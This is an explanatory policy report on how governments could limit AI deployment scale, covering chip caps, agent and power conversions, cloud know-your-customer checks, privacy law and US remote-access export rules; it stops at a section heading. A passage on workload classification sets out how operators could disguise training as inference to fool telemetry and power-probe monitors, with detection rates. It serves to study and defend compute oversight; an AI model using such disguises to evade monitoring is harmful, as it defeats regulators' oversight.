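# Limiting the scale of AI deployment without capping chip holdings

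## What is being limited when AI deployment is limited?

Limits on AI deployment restrict how much a trained AI model runs, rather than how a developer builds it. Governments have written very few of them. Existing laws that measure computing mostly measure the computing used to build a model, and the bluntest way to go further is to cap the number of specialised chips that a country or company may have. Between these two approaches are limits on customers, uses, software agents, identities and electricity, which differ considerably in what they restrict.

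States could want such a limit for more than one reason. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) gives the example of states agreeing to deploy powerful models widely only after someone has tested their risks to international security. A state might also worry about the number of copies running. Half a million copies of a model that finds flaws in other people's software, working around the clock, would be a problem for a government, even if a single copy would concern only a security team.

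### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for turning input text into output text. Training sets the parameters. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, the units of text it reads and writes (typically short words or pieces of words). For each batch, the model makes predictions in a forward pass, and a backward pass then calculates how to adjust the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs. It needs only forward passes and doesn't change the parameters. An actor's deployment scale is the total inference it runs, whether for customers or for itself.

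The two costs are easy to compare. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, approximates the training compute of a large language model as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's worked examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, two of the six operations belong to the forward pass. Inference therefore costs about 2 × P operations per token, and it catches up with training once the model has processed 3 × D tokens, leaving aside the extra cost of long inputs. For the Commission's example that is about 10 trillion tokens. The training figure then stays put for good, while inference keeps climbing for as long as anybody has a use for the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites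 a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts inference, with a further shift toward inference to come.

A rule that limits the size of single training runs doesn't limit how much deployment can grow afterward. The finished model is a file, and whoever has it can load it onto as many chips as they can get. Each loaded copy serves many conversations at once. A developer who kept the training run under the legal ceiling complies with the rule whether one copy is running or a million.

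More inference per task also changes what the model can do. Developers can improve answers after training by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning, sampling many attempts and keeping the best, or combining the answers of several runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds agentic scaffolding, the software that puts a model in a loop with tools and memory so that it can pursue a task over many steps. Ansari gives an illustration in which a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 with heavy inference. These round numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* contains a rough way to express the trade-off as one figure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. With equal weights (the simplest choice, but an untested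 one), a hundredfold shortfall in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute to offset it.

### What the existing thresholds count

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, once the cumulative computation "used for its training" passes 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated to July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The threshold itself does not count anything that happens when people use the model.

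The Commission's guidelines count inference toward training compute when a developer runs a model to generate synthetic training data and keeps the data private. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the developer publishes the data, that compute is excluded, because nobody could distinguish the data from the rest of the public internet. Forward passes for safety evaluations are also excluded. Whether a forward pass counts therefore depends on what happens to its output, and passes that produce output for paying customers never count.

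The American threshold was higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, according to the text quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. This second duty came closer to deployment, since a large cluster can serve users as well as train models, but it set no ceiling and did not require anyone to report how much inference the cluster ran. President Trump rescinded the whole order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

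Ansari compares the two thresholds with Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI and finds that none of the three includes an obligation on inference. Legislators could add one with its own threshold, but they would then need to tell inference apart from training. In a companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari warns that this may get harder. Monitors can currently separate the two as long as their computational signatures stay distinct, but the two kinds of work are growing more alike.

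### What a cap on chips bounds

A chip holdings cap limits the number or total performance of the AI chips an actor may possess, regardless of what the chips are used for.

The United States came close to capping other countries' chip holdings in January 2025. Its AI diffusion rule let buyers without special validation in countries that were not close allies purchase up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs) per country, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government could double that limit by signing an arrangement with Washington. A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, explains that the legal unit was total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations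 per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of the operation. NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,824, and 50,000 of them have a combined TPP of about 791 million.

The AI Diffusion Rule set a quota on chip exports over a period, which is not quite a cap on holdings, because it didn't cover chips that a country already had or made itself. The rule was never really tried, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. American officials were still discussing limits on chip sales in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Each Chinese company could buy up to 75,000 H200 chips under that proposal, and comparable AMD chips would count toward the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent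 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is much stricter. It would cap the size of training runs and let anyone keep at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

A cap on chip holdings limits how many operations per second a party can perform on its own hardware, for training and inference combined, and therefore how many it can perform in a year. It does not directly limit how many tokens or agents the party can produce, because that also depends on the model and the software. If the cap applies to the chips a party possesses, it does not cover chips the party rents from others.

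### Five other things to count

The alternatives each count something different:

- Customer identification and usage monitoring count customers: compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips or run data centres for others, must establish who each customer is and may have to meter what that customer runs.
- A use-based licence counts uses, because the permission depends on what somebody computes, for whom and in what quantity.
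- A ceiling on concurrent agents counts autonomous agents, meaning AI models that run in a loop, plan, use tools and act with little human input, at the moment when they are running under one actor's control.
- Identity requirements count identities: an agent, or the person or company answerable for it, must hold a credential before it may act.
- A capacity cap counts megawatts, the electrical power of a data centre or of all data centres in a place.

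Customers, uses and identities are legal categories, and no formula turns them into chips. Agents and megawatts are another matter.

### From chips to agents and megawatts

Two short formulas join the physical units:

Concurrent agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Facility power = chips × kilowatts per chip, with cooling and everything else included

Take 10,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. The 10,000 is an assumption, as is the idea that every chip is busy serving; the other inputs come from published figures. For throughput, NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results from MLPerf, the industry's shared benchmark. In its interactive test, 72 GB300 chips produced 260,098 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download). That is about 3,600 tokens per second per chip. The test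 allows at most 15 milliseconds per token for each user, which is the same as 67 tokens per second. So the chips could keep about

10,000 × 3,600 ÷ 67 ≈ 540,000

streams of text going at once.

MLPerf tests single prompts and answers, though, while an agent works over hundreds of turns, with a growing history and occasional pauses to wait for a tool. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark for that kind of load. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents fixing problems in public software projects, and raises the number of simulated agents on a set of chips until the service becomes too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 chip with the large open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and a target of 30 tokens per second per agent. Artificial Analysis lists its slowest tier as 20 tokens per second, so it is unclear which speed applies.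 At NVIDIA's reported rate, ten thousand chips would run 575,000 agents. Both this and the earlier figure of 540,000 are in the hundreds of thousands, but it is luck that they are so close, since the models, speeds and workloads all differ.

For power, MUFG's *Chart of the Day 5 7 AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) gives the B300, the chip inside these systems, a rating of 1.4 kilowatts. The chip is only part of the bill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates the rest with three multipliers: 1.53 for the other parts of the server, 1.14 for networking and other equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses at peak load. Together they make 2.44. Epoch worked from the design of the slightly older GB200, so it is a further assumption that the same factor holds for the GB300. On that footing,

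10,000 × 1.4 kW × 2.44 ≈ 34 MW

Counting only the chip's rated power would give 14 MW. At a site with very good liquid cooling, the total would be about 27 MW, because *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) puts the multiplier for cooling and losses at such sites near 1.10 instead of 1.4. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, which is roughly the peak demand of New York State and about a thousand times the power in this example.

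The published ratios can mislead anyone who uses them to estimate how many agents a site can run from its power. NVIDIA also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300. Multiplying that by 34 MW gives 2.1 million agents, more than three and a half times the count from the chips. Both the ratio and the 34 MW figure are correct, but they count power differently. Artificial Analysis divides by the power measured at the chips and their memory alone, excluding processors, networking and cooling, and this measured draw is well below the chips' rated power (the two GB300 numbers together imply about 940 watts per chip). A regulator who wrote a rule based on agents per megawatt would have to specify which equipment to include and whether to use measured or rated power.

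### Why the conversion keeps moving

The inputs to both formulas vary. The number of tokens a chip produces depends heavily on how quickly each user wants them. A chip that handles many requests together reads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them for the whole batch, which is efficient, but each request then waits longer for its next token. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, includes a configuration in which raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cuts a chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. With these figures, the formula gives about 2.4 million agents on 10,000 chips at the slow setting and about 7,700 on the same chips at the fast setting, a difference of a factor of about three hundred.

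Power per chip is also partly a choice. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes racks of 36 GB200 chips with a budget of either 49.6 or 56.2 kilowatts, depending on the power limit the operator sets, and reports that running each chip somewhat below its maximum can raise the whole cluster's output. NVIDIA sells power-management software that lets operators run up to 40% more GPUs on the same amount of power, according to the company's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*.

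The work a chip can do also grows as hardware and software improve. On the agent benchmark, NVIDIA's previous-generation H200 supported 1.4 agents per chip, while the GB300 supported 57.5, about 41 times as many. This probably overstates the newer chip's advantage, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300's configuration itself, whereas Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200 and cautions that it may have more room to improve. Better software alone can also raise output. NVIDIA reports that GB300 systems produced up to 2.7 times more tokens on one DeepSeek R1 test than six months earlier, with the same equipment and power.

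The measured efficiency gain of the next generation, Vera Rubin, depends heavily on the test. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when running coding agents at 160 tokens per second per user. In the interactive MLPerf test, throughput per chip was 2.5 times the GB300's. MUFG's chart rates the new chip at 2.3 kilowatts and the GB300 at 1.4, so the gain per rated watt was about 1.5 times. The two tests used different models, workloads and speeds. If a treaty used one agreed factor to adjust for progress, the parties would probably argue at length about which test to use.

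So it is reasonable to plan for a tenfold gain in tokens per chip. If the power per chip and the speed per agent stay the same, that gain would let the 10,000 chips in the example run 5.75 million agents instead of 575,000, still using 34 MW.

| What the rule fixes | What stays the same | What the tenfold gain changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 chips | Agents rise to 5.75 million |
| Megawatts | 34 MW | Agents rise to 5.75 million |
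| Concurrent agents | 575,000 agents | 1,000 chips and 3.4 MW are now enough to run them |
| Identities | The number of operators, if each operator needs one | The number of credentials rises tenfold if each agent needs one |
| Customers | The customer list | The same customers can buy ten times the output |
| Uses | The list of permitted purposes | Each purpose can absorb ten times the output, unless the licence fixes a quantity |

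Chip caps and capacity caps therefore allow more deployment over time, even if everyone complies. A cap in TPP works somewhat better than a cap on the number of chips, since a faster chip uses up more of the quota. But it doesn't account for any gains from software, because TPP measures what a chip could do regardless of how well it is programmed.

The cap on agents has the opposite effect. It holds the number of agents steady but frees 9,000 chips, which their owner will not leave idle. The owner can use them for training or give each of the 575,000 agents far more computing per task, which makes a model more capable after training. A cap on tokens would at least prevent the second use. Compute providers already have a tool for this, the rate limit, which caps the requests or tokens a customer may use per minute or day.

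A customer count barely reflects any of this. Usage per customer can grow even without better chips. NVIDIA, citing figures from the model marketplace OpenRouter, says a single agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so a customer who switches from chatting to running agents can multiply their usage while still counting as one customer. Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) find that long, multi-turn agent work already dominates the traffic on production systems.

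### Three tests for any limit

Chips and megawatts are easier to measure than tokens or agents. They are physical, and people know how to count them, although it can be unclear which megawatts to include. A token count depends on which tokens are included. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* now counts input tokens as well as output tokens in its main throughput figure, including input that the system has kept in memory from an earlier turn and does not process again. In the agent sessions that SemiAnalysis replays, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and in theory a system can reuse about 99% of it. A legal ceiling on input tokens could therefore be a hundred times tighter or looser depending on whether reused tokens count. Agents are even harder to count. The benchmark's operators can count them because they created them and keep each one active for the whole test, but a company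 that serves real customers receives requests and has to guess which of them belong to the same agent.

An outsider has to confirm that the figure is complete as well as accurate, and a good meter helps only with accuracy. Baker and colleagues divide verification in the same way. Inspectors have to check that a state's declared uses of computing are what the state claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, either inside known data centres or in hidden ones. An accurate reading of 34 MW from a declared site does not reveal a second building that nobody reported. Similarly, a provider's customer records can be flawless and still leave out everyone who owns their own chips.

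The remaining test is whether the quantity tracks what deployed AI can do. Baker and colleagues separate this from verification. Even if inspectors established beyond doubt that a state had kept to a technical rule, it would take a separate analysis to show that the rule dealt with the danger. The fast fleet has 7,700 agents, each writing 260 tokens per second, and the slow fleet has 2.4 million, each writing 25. The two count equally under a limit on chips, but under a limit on agents, the slow fleet counts as three hundred times larger. Its total output is about thirty times larger. Which of these ratios is relevant depends on the task, since some work divides well among many slow workers and some has to go through one line of reasoning, where speed matters most.

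## What can cloud providers learn about their customers and what they run?

A company that rents out AI chips has to bill its customers, so it already records who pays, which chips they use and for how many hours. Most proposals to put these records to public use come from people who worry about training. Some of their ideas work equally well for inference, but others rely on features of training that inference lacks.

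### A scheme borrowed from banks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, like those banks carry out on their clients. Only very large customers would be checked. The threshold would be set in total operations, starting at roughly the number used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The government would revise the threshold as training methods improved.

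The provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. To pass, a company would provide proof of incorporation, a list of its directors, and the names, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. The US Treasury defines a beneficial owner as anyone who substantially controls a company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check these details against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing was for.

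The provider would keep most of this information to itself, but would tell the government about customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as companies on a US sanctions list, companies with unclear funding, or anyone asking for far more computing power than the leading models need.

The banking precedent is mixed. American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime. Regulators left the reporting rules largely unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reporting and evasion then both rose sharply. By 2022, American financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on complying with rules against financial crime.

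Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost much less because so few customers would come near the threshold. A developer either trains a frontier model or uses a tiny fraction of that computing. That is plausible for training, but companies run inference at every scale, from a hobby project to a global service. Egan and Heim explicitly left inference out of their proposal. Two months later, in a comment to the US Commerce Department titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) wrote that KYC would also help monitor large-scale deployment, but they still supported a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

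Shell companies and resellers are the obvious ways around an identity check. To catch shell companies, Egan and Heim would use the questions about beneficial owners, along with government spot checks, which are realistic while customers number in the dozens. The provider would ask resellers who is subletting the chips, but would have to rely on their honesty. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest that providers may need to commission intelligence reports on the owners, as banks do for risky clients. They also warn that AI is making identity documents easier to forge.

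### The American rule that stayed a draft

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of all foreign customers, however little they bought. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

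The rule was based on two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first, on identifying foreign cloud customers, in 2021. The second, Biden's Executive Order 14110, supplied the duty to report on AI training but has since been rescinded. The part about AI training would therefore probably need a new legal basis, while the identity checks could still rest on the 2021 order. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article from autumn 2025, still describes the rule as a draft. A separate measure, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with foreign use of American chips through export controls.

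Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have revealed little about deployment. If a foreign company had run a million copies of a model on American chips, the provider would have had to know the company's name but not report the number of copies. The rule did not cover domestic customers.

### Working out how much a customer computes

Heim and colleagues assign compute providers four roles. Providers would secure models and data against theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them. Besides identity checks, verification includes compute accounting, which estimates how much a customer has computed, and workload classification, which infers from outside signals what kind of computing it was.

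The accounting starts from the bill:

Operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. Heim and Egan give the example of 48,000 H100 chips running for 60 days at 40% utilisation, which comes to about 10^26 operations. That is 69 million chip-hours, or around $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Customers can't easily hide an order of this size, because they have to negotiate it with the provider's sales staff. A provider that doesn't know the utilisation can assume 100% to get an upper limit on the number of operations. It can also refine the estimate with performance counters on the chips, or with measurements of network traffic and power.

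A provider can also use the number of chips and the rental time to estimate the most inference a customer could run, but the estimate is in operations, not tokens. One thousand H100s can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations in 30 days. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, that is enough for 13 trillion tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters, or 130 trillion from one with 10 billion. Any real service would process far fewer. The customer's bill would be the same for either model, and a provider that only rents out chips normally doesn't know which model is running on them.

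Heim and colleagues assessed what providers can see and how easily customers could falsify it:

| What the provider can see | What it reveals | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most the customer can have computed | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Amount and type of computing | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
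| Activity of each chip and its memory | The same, in more detail | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and model | Exactly what ran | Providers normally can't look |

Providers can get the information in the first four rows without reading the customer's content. What a customer orders is often a good clue to the type of work. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, performing the same operations at the same time and regularly exchanging updates. These chips communicate little with the outside world. For inference, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model, and the copies can be in different buildings. Each copy sends a constant stream of short messages to many internet addresses, and traffic tends to drop at night when users are asleep.

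### How reliably inference can be told from training

Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on a data set of more than 3,000 computing jobs from MIT. It distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures, which is a different problem from separating training from inference. Researchers in this field had also mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues add that a 5% error rate may be too high if every error could trigger a report to a regulator.

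In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors built into NVIDIA chips to detect training. They recorded power, temperature, memory use and six other quantities once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

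Those rates are more of a problem at a provider that mostly runs inference. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs are training, the classifier would find 99 of them and raise about 300 false alarms. A flag would therefore justify little more than asking the customer a question.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier with 20 families of disguises. They trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy averaged 92.2% across the disguises, including some they designed with knowledge of the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier did worst on a disguise that mixed brief updates to a small part of the model into long stretches of inference, where it caught only about 43% of the disguised training.

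The chip's own sensors are good enough for a cloud provider watching a tenant, because the provider controls the machine. They are less useful if the provider is the suspect, since it could replace the readings with ones recorded during an innocent workload. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped an external probe around the power cables of an H200 and took 10 million readings per second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power while the chip updated the model's parameters. Power drops because this step is mostly limited by memory speed.

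Disguising training from this probe reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. The hardest disguise to detect was again the one with small updates between stretches of inference. It went undetected fairly often until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule specifically for the dip in power. Detection then rose to at least 98%. However, they tested only one H200, and a data centre may have tens of thousands of chips.

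A limit on deployment would also reverse the incentive: both of these studies looked for people hiding training, but an operator under such a limit would want its inference to pass for training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested something close to this, using synthetic power readings like those from a meter for a whole data centre. One load was inference with power that swung 50% above and below its normal level almost once a second. All three detection methods classified it as training every time. They made the same mistake with the four other loads that were not training, and two of the three missed about half of the genuine training when the chips didn't synchronise their updates.

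Gargiulo and Kulp's finer probe might do better, because ordinary inference doesn't update parameters. But an operator could run the updates anyway and throw away the results. This disguise would use chip time that could otherwise serve users, so it would itself reduce deployment a little. No one has tested how many resources an operator would need to make inference look like training to this probe.

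*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is generally sceptical of such signals because a state could accept a 20% slowdown in training to make it look like inference. It also describes a more modest method, in which an inspector reads the code of an approved inference job while recording its power use, and afterwards checks only that power use stays close to that baseline. This could reveal that a known set of chips had switched to other work, but someone would still have to count the chips.

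### What companies that serve models record

The problem is much easier for a company that sells access to a model. It runs the model itself, so it knows what the chips are doing and can count every token. According to documentation from May 2026 that Ansari reviewed, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all count the input and output tokens of each request, with separate counts for internal reasoning tokens and for input reused from memory. A regulator could therefore include reused input in a limit or exclude it without requiring these companies to measure anything new.

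The companies also link each request to an account, but an account does not necessarily identify who is using it. Anthropic, for instance, collects identity documents only in certain circumstances. Location records are also limited. Google can log requests by region if the customer uses a regional service, and Anthropic lets customers choose between American and global processing, but these settings show where the company routed a request, not which chips handled it.

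Providers don't keep detailed logs for long. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google normally keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for some models with additional safety terms. An inspector checking an annual limit would find that most of the year's detailed logs had been deleted. The simplest fix would be to require companies to keep token counts for longer than the text, since the counts take up little space and reveal much less.

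An accurate count for each account can still misrepresent the customers, because one account may belong to an app with millions of users, while one company may hold hundreds of accounts. Ansari points out that KYC for training deals with large, identifiable customers running long jobs, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. A high threshold would miss most of these customers, but lowering it enough to catch them would mean checking almost everybody.

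As a partial answer, Heim and Egan propose that cloud companies report every six months how much computing they have contracted to each region, including to customers below the threshold. The reports would then show a sudden rise in one country even if no single customer stood out. For a limit on total deployment, these regional totals may be more useful than customers' names.

### Split purchases and private data centres

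A customer can also divide its purchases among several providers so that each sees only a small part. Heim and colleagues argue that this is difficult for training. The next generation of models will need about ten times as much computing as the largest existing model. If the threshold is set just above that model, a developer would have to spread training over more than ten providers to stay under the threshold. Few companies can supply that much computing, and training across them would be slow and awkward.

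The argument doesn't carry over to inference, because separate copies of a model don't need to communicate. A customer who rents 1,000 chips from each of ten providers can serve about as many users as one who rents 10,000 from a single provider. Detection would depend almost entirely on comparing customer lists. Providers could do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals which customers appear on two lists without revealing the rest of either. It works only if the customer uses an identity that the providers can match. American competition law may also restrict what rival companies can share, so Heim and Egan suggest that information for the regional totals could flow only from the companies to the government.

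Customers could also move to providers in countries without such rules. Heim and Egan want the United States to persuade other countries with large data centres to adopt similar schemes, and they mention tighter export controls as a fallback.

The largest gap is companies that aren't cloud customers. Google and Meta run their own models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can check them. When the developer and the provider are the same firm or close partners, both gain from false reports. Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and possibly licences for the providers themselves. Biden's executive order would have revealed some of these sites, but it only required reports on clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A company with half that many chips in one cluster could have avoided reporting it. If that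 company ran an open-weight model, no model developer would know how many tokens it generated either.

### What privacy law allows

Lu examines how much the government could constitutionally require American providers to report about their customers. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but courts generally don't extend that protection to routine business records, such as the telephone numbers a person dials. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours and usage logs the same way. Encrypted content is different because customers have taken steps to keep it private. A provider that searched through it on the government's orders might count as a government agent, and the search could then require a warrant.

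Forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption could also violate the First Amendment, since courts may treat code as speech. Lu sees less of a problem with requiring providers to report that a training run took place and how much computing it used. A duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes is more open to challenge, because the company would have to give an opinion. By this reasoning, a rule that simply meters chip-hours or tokens is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, and rules that depend on what customers are doing are less safe. The courts have not yet ruled on any of these questions for AI computing.

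A US requirement that cloud providers report on European customers could also revive a legal dispute over data transfers. The European Union's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report on foreign customers to those customers' own governments, which would pass on an agreed part of the information.

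### From a meter to a limit

With know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing, a provider would know exactly who was running the models and roughly how much computing they used, but deployment could grow as fast as before. A bank that reports a $50,000 transfer still makes the transfer, and under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer that passes the checks can likewise continue beyond the threshold and buy ten times as much computing the following year.

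Cloud providers can switch off an account at any moment, which is impossible with a chip that has already left the country, and they can ration what each customer gets. But they have no set level of use above which they must do so. A cap for each customer would not limit the total, because new customers can keep arriving, and a cap on each provider's sales would leave room for new providers. Only a national cap would limit deployment as a whole, and enforcing it would require somebody to add up the sales of every provider and the internal use of every company with its own data centre.

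The unit in which a ceiling is set also matters. A ceiling of 87.6 million chip-hours a year equals 10,000 chips running continuously, so it amounts to a chip cap for renters. Like a chip cap, it would let output grow as chips and software improve. A ceiling in tokens would keep the limit on output fixed, but a provider that rents out bare chips cannot count tokens.

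## Can permission be tied to how computing is used instead of who owns it?

A use-based licence permits an activity, regardless of who owns the chips. A government could require a licence before a data centre rents computing power to certain customers, before a developer offers a model to the public, or before a lab uses a model to design the next one. The United States now has a rule on renting computing power, and China makes companies register many AI services before launch. Licences for using AI to do AI research have only been proposed.

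### From selling chips to renting them

For years, American export controls on chips dealt mainly with where the chips went and who bought them. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, also began asking buyers in China to say who would use the chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider some chip exports to China case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The law firm Pillsbury says the change applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which includes NVIDIA's H200.

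The conditions for exporting H200 chips to China and Macau are partly about use. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must confirm that the chips won't go to restricted military, intelligence or weapons-related users. It must also describe how the buyer will prevent such users from accessing the chips remotely, and list the remote customers the buyer plans to serve in China and several other countries. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of the exports can't exceed half of what American customers receive for domestic use, so the limit rises as sales to those customers increase.

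None of this applied to a Chinese company that rented chips in a country such as Malaysia. BIS had concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports of remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

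### The November 2026 rule

BIS has now closed much of this gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. Suppliers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

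The licence formally covers the shipment of chips, but whether one is required depends on how the chips will be used. BIS can therefore restrict rentals through its established power over goods, without first having to show that a cloud service is an export.

A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted to someone else. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. This is an ordinary control on location, and it will probably affect many data centres that have no Chinese customers.

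### What the threshold comes to in chips

The number of chips that fit under the threshold is 12,000,000 divided by the chip's TPP. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of 15,824, since the H200 has more memory but the same processing speed. According to NVIDIA's published specifications, the GB200 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 40,000. The GB300 scores highest on 4-bit operations, which it performs at about 15,000 trillion per second, so its TPP is 60,000.

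| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that fit under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

This is small by the standards of AI training. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which was the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. At $5 per chip-hour, renting them all year would cost about $33 million. The rule therefore affects mid-sized deployments as well as frontier training. BIS says the rule is meant to restrict computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models.

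The rule considers use when deciding who needs a licence, but it measures the amount of use by chip capacity, in TPP. A Chinese company with access to 800 idle H100s would therefore be over the threshold, while one running 700 H100s day and night would be under it. Like any limit set in TPP, it also allows more output over time, because output per unit of TPP keeps growing. On the agent benchmark described earlier, 758 H200s could run about 1,060 coding agents at once and 200 GB300s could run 11,500, though the benchmark probably overstates the gap.

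BIS reviews applications above the threshold case by case, so it could approve a data centre with 100,000 chips or refuse one with 1,000. How much computing Chinese companies can rent will depend on these decisions, and BIS could become stricter or more lenient without changing the rule.

### Linked sites, new uses and existing services

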